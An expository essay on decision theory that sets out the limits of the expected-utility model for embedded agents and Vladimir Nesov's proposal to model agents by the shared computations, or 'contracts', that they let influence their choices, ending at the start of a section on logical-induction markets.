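# Modelling agents by the computations they allow to influence their decisions

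## The standard model of an agent and where it runs out

In decision theory, an agent is anything that can weigh options and act on one of them: a person, a firm, a computer program. The standard model treats an agent as a maximiser of expected utility. The agent has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and values, expressed as numbers attached to outcomes, and it chooses the action whose outcomes have the highest value on average. Vladimir Nesov has proposed, mainly in comments on internet forums, describing an agent instead by the computations whose results it lets affect its behaviour, and explaining coordination between two agents by a computation that they both follow. The appeal of this proposal depends on difficulties that the standard model faces when an agent's surroundings contain predictors of it, copies of it, or other agents thinking about it.

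### Beliefs, values and the theorem that joins them

A computation is a definite procedure applied to a definite input, such as dividing 1 by 7 to ten decimal places. The procedure and the input determine the result, so two machines that never communicate will both find an 8 in the tenth place. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, including observations the agent may never make. For example, a policy might be to take an umbrella if the sky is grey and to leave it at home otherwise.

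An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before some observation comes in. Bayes' rule turns the prior into new probabilities afterwards. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

An ideal Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every way the world might be and updates those probabilities as it observes more. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. One toss lands heads. A two-headed coin was certain to land heads and a fair coin had an even chance, so the overall probability of heads was 3/4, and the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. After a second head, it rises to 4/5.

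The standard model derives an agent's utilities from its choices between lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a given probability. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. They are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam otherwise. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4, which is the lottery's expected utility.

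Why should anyone rank lotteries by their averages? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944, by placing four conditions on an agent's preferences:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
2. Transitivity: if it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
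4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a mixture of B with some third lottery is at least as good as a mixture of A with that same lottery in the same proportions.

For all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, the theorem states that an agent's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. An agent that meets the conditions therefore behaves as if it maximised expected utility, whatever goes on inside it. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so comparing two agents' functions can't show which of them wants Cardiff more.

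The conditions have critics. The argument for transitivity is strong, because someone with circular preferences could make a series of trades, pay for one of them, and end up with what she started with minus the money. Independence is easier to doubt. In the Allais paradox, one of 100 tickets is drawn, and many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble in which ticket 1 wins nothing, tickets 2 to 34 win $2,500 and the rest win $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 win nothing under either option, many people prefer the gamble instead. Independence forbids this switch because both options changed in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility remains the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality despite standing challenges from risk aversion, unbounded value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities.

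Copies and predictors raise a different problem, which starts with how the agent's options are defined. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in each lottery as given. Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in 1954. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If the agent's preferences among acts obey a longer list of axioms, they determine both a utility function and a unique probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. But Savage defined states as features of the world that the agent cannot control, so the definition itself separates the agent from its environment.

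The forum post *the entangled dimensions of decision theory 5* separates two questions that are easy to confuse: how to rank prospects, and which prospect belongs to which action. Expected utility is only a way to rank prospects. To work out which prospect belongs to an action, an agent has to ask what would happen if it chose that action. This could mean what the agent should expect on learning that it had chosen the action, what would change if something outside the agent set the action, or what else would differ if the agent's decision procedure produced that output. All three readings give the same answer for a gambler at a roulette wheel, which is why the ambiguity is rarely noticed.

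### Knowing everything that follows

To apply Bayes' rule, an agent must know how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. As Bloom and Demski point out in *Logical Uncertainty*, this requires knowing what each hypothesis implies. Standard probability theory assumes that agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they are certain of every truth of logic and mathematics and of every consequence of what they believe.

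*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates what this leaves out with a computer whose program the observer knows. She may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss she did not see, which is empirical uncertainty and can be resolved only by looking. Or the program may report whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, and she has not worked it out. This is logical uncertainty, which she can resolve by thinking alone.

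Probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false. So a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

Any laptop can calculate the 87,653rd digit of pi, but nobody can calculate digits that are far enough out. The record calculation reached 314 trillion digits after one server had worked continuously for nearly 110 days (Guinness World Records, *Pi-high computing achievement*, 2026). *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent who must choose between a sure payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of the 10<sup>100</sup>th binary digit, 0 or 1. The standard theory implies only that the agent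 should calculate the digit and take the bet if it is a 1, which almost certainly no physical agent can do. An agent who cannot predict the digit better than a coin toss values the bet at 0.5 and should take the 0.6, but the standard theory cannot justify this sensible choice.

Savage had already noticed that bets on remote digits of pi are awkward for the theory. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that the problem is general and concerns logical consequence as much as logical truth. The theory requires a person to act on all the implications of what she knows, even when working one out would take more effort than the prize is worth. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, describes a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knew the rules and could see every piece, so an explanation of the mate would add no new information. Schwarz concludes that the player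 had the information but failed to access it, and finds it unhelpful to model this failure by giving probabilities to impossible situations. Garrabrant and colleagues do put probabilities on unproved mathematical claims, so they disagree with Schwarz at least about the remedy. On either account, a bounded agent may know exactly which computation would answer its question and still lack the answer.

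### An agent inside the world it acts on

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the standard model with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sends the game button presses and receives pixels. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his head, and only has to find the button presses that score best. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it, and it may contain other copies of her. Her choice is also a fact about the world, and since she will do only one thing, it is unclear what "if I did something else" refers to. The embedded-agency problem is to find a theory of agents like Emmy that is as clear as the existing theory of agents like Alexei. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the contrast in Bayesian terms. A decoupled agent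 has beliefs about environments, while an embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, including its own policy, so its own actions can be evidence about everything else.

Emmy can run into trouble even when no other agents are involved. Suppose she is choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, is logically omniscient, and knows her own program. Then she already knows that she will take the $10, so the probability that she takes the $5 is zero. To work out what she would get if she took the $5, she would have to divide zero by zero in the usual formula for conditional probability.

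The problem is worse when the agent's payoff depends on a prediction of its choice. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with two options. One pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the certain 1/2, and pays 0 otherwise. If a logically omniscient agent will take the certain 1/2, it knows that the other option is worth 1, so it should switch. If it will take the other option, it knows that this option is worth 0, so it should again switch. No deterministic agent can therefore satisfy the standard theory here. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that the offer is extreme and chose it for its simplicity, but a game between rational players has the same elements, because each player's environment includes someone trying to predict what that player will do.

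Two agents who reason about each other can also fail to reach any conclusion. If each predicts the other by running the other's program, the simulations nest forever and neither agent finishes. Learning from experience does not obviously help. A Bayesian learner usually needs a prior that gives some probability to the truth, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This assumption is consistent for a single agent, even if it may be unrealistic, but it may be contradictory for several. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players could predict each other's moves and both played to win, each would falsify the other's prediction.

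Game theory avoids this problem with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. In this game, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. Demski and Garrabrant object that this assumes the players have a correct picture of the world and leaves out how they might learn it. They credit one general solution, the reflective oracle, which is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that consult the same device. It randomises its answer when a definite one would be paradoxical. Players with such an oracle can learn about each other, but they need unlimited computing power, which makes them logically omniscient again.

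### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a game in which individually sensible choices lead to a result that is bad for everyone. Two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

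Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating then gives 2p on average, and defecting gives 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. If both players reason this way, they both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, then let two identical deterministic programs play, each knowing that the other is identical. Neither program's move causes the other's, but the moves must match, so the cells with 3 and 0 cannot occur, and either both get 2 or both get 1. In the argument for defecting, p stayed fixed while the agent's own move varied. In Savage's terms, the copy's move was treated as a state beyond the agent's control, and the dispute is over whether it should be. Many decision theorists hold that it should, and that defecting even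 against a perfect copy is rational, because no move by the other player makes cooperation the better reply. Soares and Fallenstein answer that this reasoning neglects a logical connection between the two moves merely because it is not causal. They concede that a programmer who could alter a single copy after the copying should make that copy defect.

Cooperating can still be better when the copy is imperfect. If the other player makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time, whichever move that is, cooperating yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, the two averages are equal when the players' moves match 75% of the time.

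An agent that treats its own action as evidence and picks the action that would be the best news can also do badly, as an example from Soares and Fallenstein shows. A trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether the scandal is coming, and sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. The program has an accurate model of this setup. Once the message arrives, paying would be good news because it would mean that there is no scandal, so a program that follows the evidence pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. A program disposed to pay loses about $100 million on average, nearly all of it to the researcher, while one disposed to refuse loses $600,000 on average,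 all of it to scandals that would have happened anyway.

The two cases differ in where the agent's own computation appears. The copy's move results from the same procedure that the agent is running. The researcher's forecast also results from that procedure, but the scandal does not.

Players who do not share a program have to rely on what they know about each other. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who have each heard privately that their instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them announces it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge. Coordination seems to require all those levels. Suppose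 Robert and Liz have lost each other in a four-floor department store. Robert should go to the second floor only if he expects Liz to go there, and she will go only if she expects him to, so he needs expectations about her expectations about his, with no obvious place to stop. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in a 1969 book on convention, and the economist Robert Aumann defined it independently in 1976.

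Two copies of one program need no such tower to act alike, because a single computation determines both moves. Each must still know that it faces a copy if that is to be its reason for cooperating. A computation influences an agent when the agent's action depends on the computation's result. The bettor on pi would welcome the influence of a computation that she cannot finish, while the trading program is worse off because it let a forecast of its own behaviour influence it to pay. It may therefore help to describe an agent by the computations it allows to influence it.

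## The proposal: agents that follow shared computations

Most agents that would gain from coordinating have very little in common, unlike two copies of one program. Nesov proposes that two agents who differ in almost every respect can still coordinate if each lets the result of the same small computation affect what it does. No paper sets out this proposal. Nesov developed it in short forum comments from 2009 onwards, often in reply to other people's questions, and changed the vocabulary over time without giving a formula.

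### Two agents and a third computation

Acausal coordination is coordination between agents who cannot communicate or otherwise affect each other. In the usual account, agent P models agent Q while Q models P, so their simulations of each other may nest forever. The forum post *humans do acausal coordination all the time* argues that voters and recyclers already reason acausally, and Nesov questioned the usual account in a comment on the post. When P and Q model each other, both are modelling a joint system that contains them. Something much simpler, R, could replace that system. R would be an idea that P and Q both hold, and it would influence each agent's actions only as much as that agent allows.

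Suppose two huge programs, P and Q, play the Prisoner's Dilemma. They were written by different authors and neither can predict the other, but both have read a ten-line program, R, and let it choose their move. Their moves then match, as the moves of two copies would, without P having to work out what the rest of Q would do. If R selects the move that gives its followers the highest payoff, it returns "cooperate", because each follower gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

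*Acausal normalcy* proposes another way to escape the endless nesting, in which each agent writes an argument or a formal proof about the other. Nested arguments can end even when nested simulations don't. But P and Q still have to reason about each other, and each may be very complicated. R can be small because it doesn't need full knowledge of P and Q, just as a practical agent doesn't need full knowledge of its surroundings. P and Q can therefore know R perfectly without fully knowing each other or themselves. Knowing R perfectly here means knowing its procedure, and it may still take a long time to work out what R will return.

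The proposal relies on a computation having the same result no matter who runs it or why. In Nesov's example, 23 + 17 is 40 even for someone who gets the sum wrong. The same premise underlies *far coordination*, which aims to use it to coordinate a civilisation spread too widely to exchange messages.

Soares has a similar thought about himself in *notes on can you control the past*. He doubts that he, as a whole person, can control the past, but his decision algorithm for a simple problem may be able to, because a predictor may already have run it and the algorithm controls what follows wherever it runs. Soares's algorithm is still a part of Soares, whereas Nesov's R belongs to neither party. Nesov makes this change because it is uncertain which facts an individual's decision algorithm already contains and which it takes as input. He therefore draws the boundary around whatever common knowledge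 the parties have of each other, and treats that as one decision procedure for all of them. The parties can reach some common knowledge much more easily than common knowledge of the two complete algorithms they had beforehand.

People may not meet even that requirement. Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, accepts some of the arguments that ordinary people do not share common knowledge, and attributes it only to ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind. On that view, a theory of decision procedures built from common knowledge would predict nothing about how people actually behave.

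### Shared knowledge and logical dependence

The idea grew out of discussions in 2009 and 2010 about one agent in several places. Nesov imagined sending a perfect simulation of your mind away on a spaceship. While neither you nor the simulation receives any news from outside, you both compute the same thing, so your decision also settles what happens on the ship, faster than any signal could. If the same news reaches both of you at the same point in your thinking, you continue to compute the same thing and can both use the news. News that reaches only you doesn't help you control what happens on the ship, because the simulation can't draw the same conclusions from it, so this kind of control extends only as far as your shared knowledge.

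Nesov called the tie between the two computations logical dependence. In another comment, Nesov applied the idea to a single agent who has to decide in many possible situations. Each decision should be the best one given all the others, so the decisions have to be coordinated. This can happen only through the algorithm they share and the logical dependencies between what the agent knows in each situation. Nesov observed that it then no longer seems to matter that the decisions belong to one agent. Any agents face the same problem, and so do processes that are not quite agents.

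Wei Dai, who had proposed the decision theory under discussion, objected that nobody knew how to calculate such dependence, except between programs that are identical or easy to prove equivalent. Dai described two similar agents who play the Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, where the second has enough computing power to simulate the first. After the simulation, the second player knows the first move for certain, so it no longer treats that move as correlated with its own and defects. The first player expects this and defects too, so the extra computing power leaves both worse off. Nesov asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection. Dai replied that the theory as formulated gave it no choice, because the part that worked out logical consequences was a black box and might run the simulation regardless. One way for an agent to choose which calculations its move will depend on is to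 agree to follow R before anyone has worked out what anyone will do.

### Contracts and adjudicators

Nesov calls R a contract when two or more agents follow it. Such a contract needs no formal agreement or enforcement. Nesov's examples among people who can talk to each other are laws, social norms, moral principles and rules of duty. Each determines only a narrow aspect of a person's behaviour, and does so in the same way for many people.

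An adjudicator is a contract that is itself an agent. An adjudicator for a road would use what it knew about the drivers and their surroundings to work out what each driver should do, whereas a fixed speed limit is at most a contract, since it gives the same number whatever the traffic. An adjudicator acts on the world only through its followers, whose actions may have nothing in common except the adjudicator's algorithm. Nesov suggests that to make sense of this position it would need something like functional decision theory, which evaluates a decision by what would follow if the decision procedure gave a certain output wherever it runs. The adjudicator's values need not be those of any of its followers.

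An algorithm's choices can even determine which copies of an agent exist to run it. Nesov imagines distant rooms, numbered 1 to 5 on the outside, where copies of an agent each write an integer on a blackboard. Only the rooms whose numbers are within 1 of that integer have a copy in them. If the algorithm writes 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4, but if it writes 7, all the rooms are empty. Nesov takes such cases as a reason to think of the agent as the algorithm, and of the people in the rooms as places where it runs.

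The discussion under *humans do acausal coordination all the time* centred on how much thinking a contract has to involve. The post says voters reason like this: people who think as I do will decide as I do, so I should vote, and then we all will. It finds the same reasoning in recyclers, and in dieters who treat a diet as a joint effort with their future selves. Several commenters objected that turnout is public, so voting has ordinary causal effects on later voters, and that many people vote out of habit or loyalty and supply the reasoning afterwards. The post notes that almost nobody volunteers extra tax, although a similar argument would recommend it. One commenter thought it simpler to say that voting is normal and paying extra tax isn't. This explanation is compatible with Nesov's account, in which a norm is already a contract, but in such cases the account adds little to the familiar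 observation that people follow norms.

Another commenter proposed starting with two rocks that have "cooperate" painted on them, which coordinate without any computation, and working up gradually to very intelligent programs. The reply was that coordination counts as acausal only if someone accurately models what would happen if they chose differently, and chooses partly because of that model. Nesov's two terms cover both positions, since the painted rocks resemble a contract that always returns the same answer, and an agent that meets the stricter test is an adjudicator.

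Sharing an input can help players coordinate in ways that good judgement alone cannot. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* proves a limit on what two players can guarantee if they see imperfect observations of the payoffs and choose independently, and proves that they can do better with a shared random number. For example, suppose two players want to pick the same action, A or B. Each sees a reading between 0 and 1, the two readings may differ slightly, and both players pick A at 0 and B at 1. If they choose independently, they match more than half the time only when both are more likely to pick the same action. The more likely action has to switch somewhere between 0 and 1, and players with readings on either side of the switch match at most half the time. Now suppose both see the same random number between 0 and 1, and each picks B if their reading is above it. If their readings differ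 by 0.01, they mismatch only when the number falls between the readings, which happens one time in a hundred. A random number is not a computation, but an agreed stretch of the digits of pi might work as well for players who had not yet computed it.

### The terms on which an agent follows

Nesov requires an agent to let a contract influence it before knowing the contract's result, and to keep to this whatever the result turns out to be. P may examine R's general properties, such as whose interests R takes into account, but may not wait for R's answer before deciding whether to follow it. If P follows R only when R recommends what P would have done anyway, R has no influence on P, and an adjudicator that knew this would have no reason to take P into account. P's decision is therefore whether to commit to the contract. Until P works out what R will return, several answers remain possible as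 far as P can tell, and Nesov locates the relevant alternatives in this logical uncertainty. Nesov also expects that following contracts whose results nobody has computed yet would prevent commitment races, in which each agent gains by binding itself first.

An adjudicator also needs to know how far its followers will follow it. Consider an example that is not Nesov's. P and Q can each join a venture or stay out. Staying out pays 2, and joining pays 4 if the other joins and 0 otherwise. Each follows R with probability q, independently of the other, and otherwise stays out. If R returns "stay out", each gets 2. If R returns "join", each gets on average

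q × 4q + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 2q + 4q².

The average is more than 2 only when q is above 1/2. It is 3.44 at q = 0.9 and 1.76 at q = 0.3. R cannot give good advice without some information about q. In Nesov's account, if the agents have common knowledge of how much influence they allow R, R knows this too.

Agents can follow many contracts at once, and Nesov thinks that concentrating on any single one is probably not useful without communication. Agents then need to find contracts that others also follow, and Nesov suggests they might find them in algorithmic priors, which are starting probabilities over possible programs. Such a contract would have to cover the range of situations in which agents might follow it, in enough detail to be useful to them, and those agents would have to be able to retrace its reasoning to learn what it concluded for their own case. A contract that covers too little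 of that range cannot coordinate its followers, but one that covers too much requires more computation than they can carry out. Nesov identifies this as the practical difficulty and does not solve it.

### A notation for influence

The account can be put more compactly. The notation below is a reconstruction and does not appear in the comments. Write

action = f(observation, r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>k</sub>),

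where each r is the result of some computation and f is the rule by which the agent combines these results with what it observes. The agent fixes f before it knows any of the r's. A computation influences the agent if, for some observation and some values of the other results, changing that computation's result changes the action. P and Q share a contract if one and the same computation influences both of them. A result may itself be a policy, in which case P and Q look up different entries in the same table. If f simply returns r<sub>1</sub>, the agent defers to the first computation entirely. If there are three results, each of them "go" or "stay", and f takes the majority, then each computation has influence, because its result settles the matter whenever the other two differ.

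"Changing r<sub>1</sub> with the rest held fixed" is well defined for f, since a function has a value for every combination of inputs, but it is undefined for the world. A computation has only one result, so there is no world in which 23 + 17 is 41, and nothing determines what else would be different in such a world. Suppose r<sub>1</sub> is R's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma and r<sub>2</sub> is P's forecast of what Q will do, where Q follows R. Someone who changes r<sub>1</sub> from "cooperate" to "defect" and leaves r<sub>2</sub> alone repeats the argument for defecting against a copy. The observation may also depend on r<sub>1</sub>, if a predictor who has run R arranged what P sees.

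It is not even obvious where in the world a computation appears. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, addressed this with Newcomb's problem. An agent may take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. Nesov writes the whole situation as a program with no inputs. The agent's own program appears in it once, where the agent chooses. The predictor uses a second program, which returns the same answer as the agent's but may look nothing like it. An agent who assumed that it controlled only the place where its own program appears would misunderstand its situation. It has to work out the dependence for itself, by proving a pair of statements:

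- If the agent takes one box, the payoff is $1,000,000.
- If the agent takes both boxes, the payoff is $1,000.

After proving these statements, the agent takes one box. The second statement then has a false condition, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then". "If the agent takes both boxes, the payoff is $2,000" would be just as true. The method works only because the agent normally can't prove in advance which action it will not take. If it could, it could prove anything about that action's consequences. In the discussion below the post, Nesov suggests having the agent perform any action that it proves it will not perform, so that a sound reasoner never finds such a proof.

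Experience can correct some of an agent's beliefs about what follows from R's possible results, but only one of those results ever occurs. Two agents could agree on every mathematical fact they can check and still disagree about what would have happened if R had returned something else.

Nesov has looked for better mathematics. In *Against Time in Agent Models*, johnswentworth (2022) argued that agents made of many parts do not fit on a single timeline, because some events within them have no definite order. Nesov replied with a sketch based on domain theory, which describes a program by the partial results it has produced so far. One partial result counts as later than another if every statement the theory allows about the earlier one is still true of the later one. Once a program has printed 0.14, the statement "the output begins with 0.14" will stay true, but "the program has printed only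 two decimals" may become false. An agent that reasons only with statements that stay true can keep all its knowledge as its own decisions move it forward. When Demski asked how well this captured what they were after, Nesov admitted to having only a sense of direction and a lot of theory to study.

### Burning $1,000 for a distant donation

One commenter, who didn't understand how contracts worked, asked Nesov about a concrete case. Late in the history of the universe, civilisation is splitting into regions that can no longer affect each other. You learn that one region, which split off before you were born, contains Omega, a near-perfect predictor. Omega will donate $1,000,000 to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. You care about charity. The commenter asked whether you should burn the money, and what the contract is in this story.

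If Omega predicts perfectly, and a dollar burned matters as much as a dollar donated, burning is better by $998,000. If Omega's donation instead matches your choice with probability p, whichever choice you make, burning is better on average by (2p − 1) × $999,000 − $1,000, which is positive once p exceeds about 50.05%. The calculation assumes only that the donation is correlated with your choice, so it doesn't require a contract.

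Nesov answered that the contract is the fact that Omega exists, makes this offer, and is dealing with someone who knows this. The fact implies that you should burn the money, so you do. Omega can also infer from it what you will conclude, because your knowledge is part of the fact. Both parties therefore follow the same reasoning. Nesov added that this reasoning should influence them whatever it concludes. If the fact doesn't imply that you should burn the money, you should not burn it, and Omega does not donate the million. Nesov conceded that the contract formulation is not very helpful here. It helps more when the contract is an agent that has to examine a situation and decide what to do. For Nesov, the example illustrates that a contract can be much simpler than the agents it coordinates or the worlds they live in.

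The commenter had anticipated one such use, in which a large, inscrutable agent could create a small, understandable one and give it some power. The commenter objected that the small agent would depend on the large one, so it would be just as hard to decide whether to accept its proposals. Nesov replied with the example of adding 23 and 17. The large agent's reasons determine whether a small computation has any influence in a given situation, but they don't affect what it returns.

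This answers a worry about R's content, but the commenter was more worried about R's influence. How can you tell that the giant messy agent on the other side will follow the contract, and won't just let you waste your resources? People who deal with each other repeatedly can inspect the contract, or the delegate that the other party sends. Agents who cannot interact can't inspect either one. They also have an incentive to mislead, as the same commenter had explained with another example. Suppose you and a stranger can each make what you want yourselves at half efficiency, or make what the other wants at full efficiency. If you each work alone, you each get half a unit. If you trade, you each get a full unit. You do best, with one and a half units, if you look like someone who will trade and then keep your effort for yourself.

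According to Nesov, working out who follows the contract is useful only to the extent that the contract can compute this itself, because otherwise it could not use the knowledge to coordinate anyone. You only have to follow the contract. It does not need to model any particular counterparty. It reasons about the whole class of agents who might follow it, without considering your own circumstances, and may need only a rough fact about that class. For example, an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough others join, depends on how many followers there are, not on who they are. The commenter found this too abstract and detached from particular cases.

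The commenter has the stronger argument here. Even if the contract should estimate how many agents follow it, someone has to make that estimate, and R's own code provides no evidence about what strangers do with R's result. Nesov likewise says elsewhere that contracts describe what coordination might look like once established, and that the central question is how to establish it.

### A third party whom both can imagine

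Richard Ngo has suggested one way for agents to decide what to follow, in a comment that Ngo called vague and speculative. In Ngo's example, agents A and B would gain by cooperating, but unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they don't face one clear choice between cooperating and defecting. Each has to take a long series of actions, with many chances to gain a subtle advantage at the other's expense. An agreement of the form "if you do X, I will do Y" would have to list every such chance in advance. Ngo proposes that they instead agree "if you follow Z's advice, so will I", where Z is someone both trust as moral, neutral and competent. Z would advise against taking an unforeseen opportunity to cheat. Z need not be present, since A and B can ask themselves what Z would say.

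If A and B can hardly communicate, Z has to be a Schelling point, an option that people choose without consulting each other because it stands out. A less suitable Z that both would think of may then be better than an ideal one that only A has thought of. Two members of one religion could choose its central figure. Members of different religions could follow the compromise their central figures would have reached, so Z may also be a group. Ngo treats updateless choice as another way of picking Z. In updateless choice, an agent sets aside information until it no longer knows whether it is A or B.

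A well-known Z is easy to agree on but hard to compute. A and B each have to imagine Z's advice, and if they imagine it differently, as followers of the same prophet often do, they are following two computations. A short program would prevent this disagreement, but strangers are less likely to think of the same program than of the same prophet. Nesov, replying to Ngo, preferred a Z quite unlike A or B, possibly much smaller and more legible. Such a Z could still be an agent, and could eventually become more capable than A or B were when they set it up. It would have to remain a single Z, aware of its position beside each of them, rather than split into two versions that lose contact with each other.

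Another participant doubted that this idea could solve miscoordination in general, and thought it was at most a practical way to help agents that are already nice enough start cooperating. Nesov replied that it was not about niceness, and gave the example of a neural network learning about the world, where one of the parties cannot be nice or nasty.

### Beliefs as contracts

"Beliefs are contracts between a mind and its object of study," Nesov wrote in that reply, and the mind uses them to control the object. For example, a harbour master might use a tide table to schedule a ship's departure for high water. The departure coincides with the high tide because the calculation behind the table captures how the sea behaves, even though the sea doesn't perform that calculation. In another comment, Nesov describes embedded agents as explaining their environment with bounded computations that need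 not literally exist in it. The agent needs to know, before running such a computation, that it captures information about the environment.

In a longer comment, Nesov identifies the parties to the contract as the agent and the world. The agent is an abstract computation, possibly too large for anyone to run, and the world contains only flawed and limited versions of it. The agent's knowledge of the world is a contract between the two. Conversely, the flawed versions are the world's knowledge of the agent, although this knowledge is not acquired on purpose. When two agents act in one world, Nesov counts three parties.

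Nesov uses the transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, as a working example. Training on text produces circuits, small groups of connections that each do a recognisable job, such as continuing a repeated phrase. In Nesov's view, learning establishes coordination between a circuit and the matching pattern in the world. A language model follows many circuits at once, and each adds to the scores that the model gives to possible next words, much as an agent might let many contracts influence a single action. The analogy fits the reconstructed notation fairly well, because training fixes the weights, which correspond to f, before the model reads a new sentence and its circuits produce their results.

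Nesov goes further and treats ordinary control, in which an agent picks actions for their effects, as a special case of coordination. On this view, decision theories usually stay too close to that special case. But P and Q each allow R to influence them and could have refused, whereas the sea cannot allow or refuse anything, so the harbour master cannot negotiate a better tide. In this case, "contract" means only that two things vary together in a way that one of them can use.

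Despite an apparent conflict, the extension is also compatible with the condition that an agent follow a contract whatever its result, provided the agent decides in advance how a computation's record will affect its influence and doesn't reduce that influence because the latest answer is unwelcome. A sensible harbour master can then stop using a tide table after a few ships have run aground. An agent would still consider an unwelcome forecast from a forecaster who has been right nine times out of ten, and would gradually give less weight to one who keeps being wrong.

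## Influence over beliefs: logical induction

An agent that consults several forecasters needs a rule for how much each one can influence its beliefs, and for how that influence changes as their track records grow. Logical induction, a theory by Garrabrant and colleagues, provides such a rule for beliefs about mathematics and the results of computations. The agent's beliefs are prices in a market, and the computations that influence those beliefs are traders. A trader that bets badly loses money and so has less influence on prices.

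### A market with two traders

The principle is easiest to see in a simpler market than the one Garrabrant and colleagues construct. Traders A and B have $0.50 each. A gives some statement a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.5. A "yes" share pays $1 if the statement is true, and a "no" share pays $1 if it is false. Each trader spends all its money on the two kinds of share, in proportion to its probabilities. A therefore spends $0.45 on yes and $0.05 on no, while B spends $0.25 on each.

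One yes share and one no share always pay $1 between them, so the market can issue one of each in return for the traders' $1. The yes share sells for the $0.70 that the traders bid for it, and the no share for $0.30. The price of the yes share is the average of the two probabilities, weighted by wealth:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

Suppose the statement proves true. A paid 0.45/0.70 of the price of the yes share, so A now has $0.643 and B has $0.357. If both quote the same probabilities for the next statement, its price will be

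0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757.

If the first statement had proved false, A would have kept only 0.05/0.30 of the dollar, or $0.167, and the next price would have been 0.567.

This is Bayesian updating in another form. If A and B are hypotheses with prior probability 1/2 each, and the evidence has probability 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B, then Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.70 = 0.643. In general, a trader with wealth w that gave probability p to a true statement ends up with wealth w × p ÷ price. The trader's initial wealth corresponds to the prior, and the price corresponds to the overall probability of the evidence.

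The rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a harbour master has two tide tables. The first gives each departing ship a 0.99 probability of clearing the sandbar, and the second gives 0.9. If a ship runs aground, the first table loses nine tenths of its weight relative to the second, and it takes 25 safe departures to make up the loss.

This market would work badly for mathematics. Each trader must quote a probability for every statement, even though a computation may be reliable only on one narrow pattern. If no mixture of the original traders predicts well, moving wealth between them will not make the price accurate. Also, wealth moves only when someone finds out whether a statement is true, and a proof may be centuries away or not exist.

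### Sentences, prices and traders

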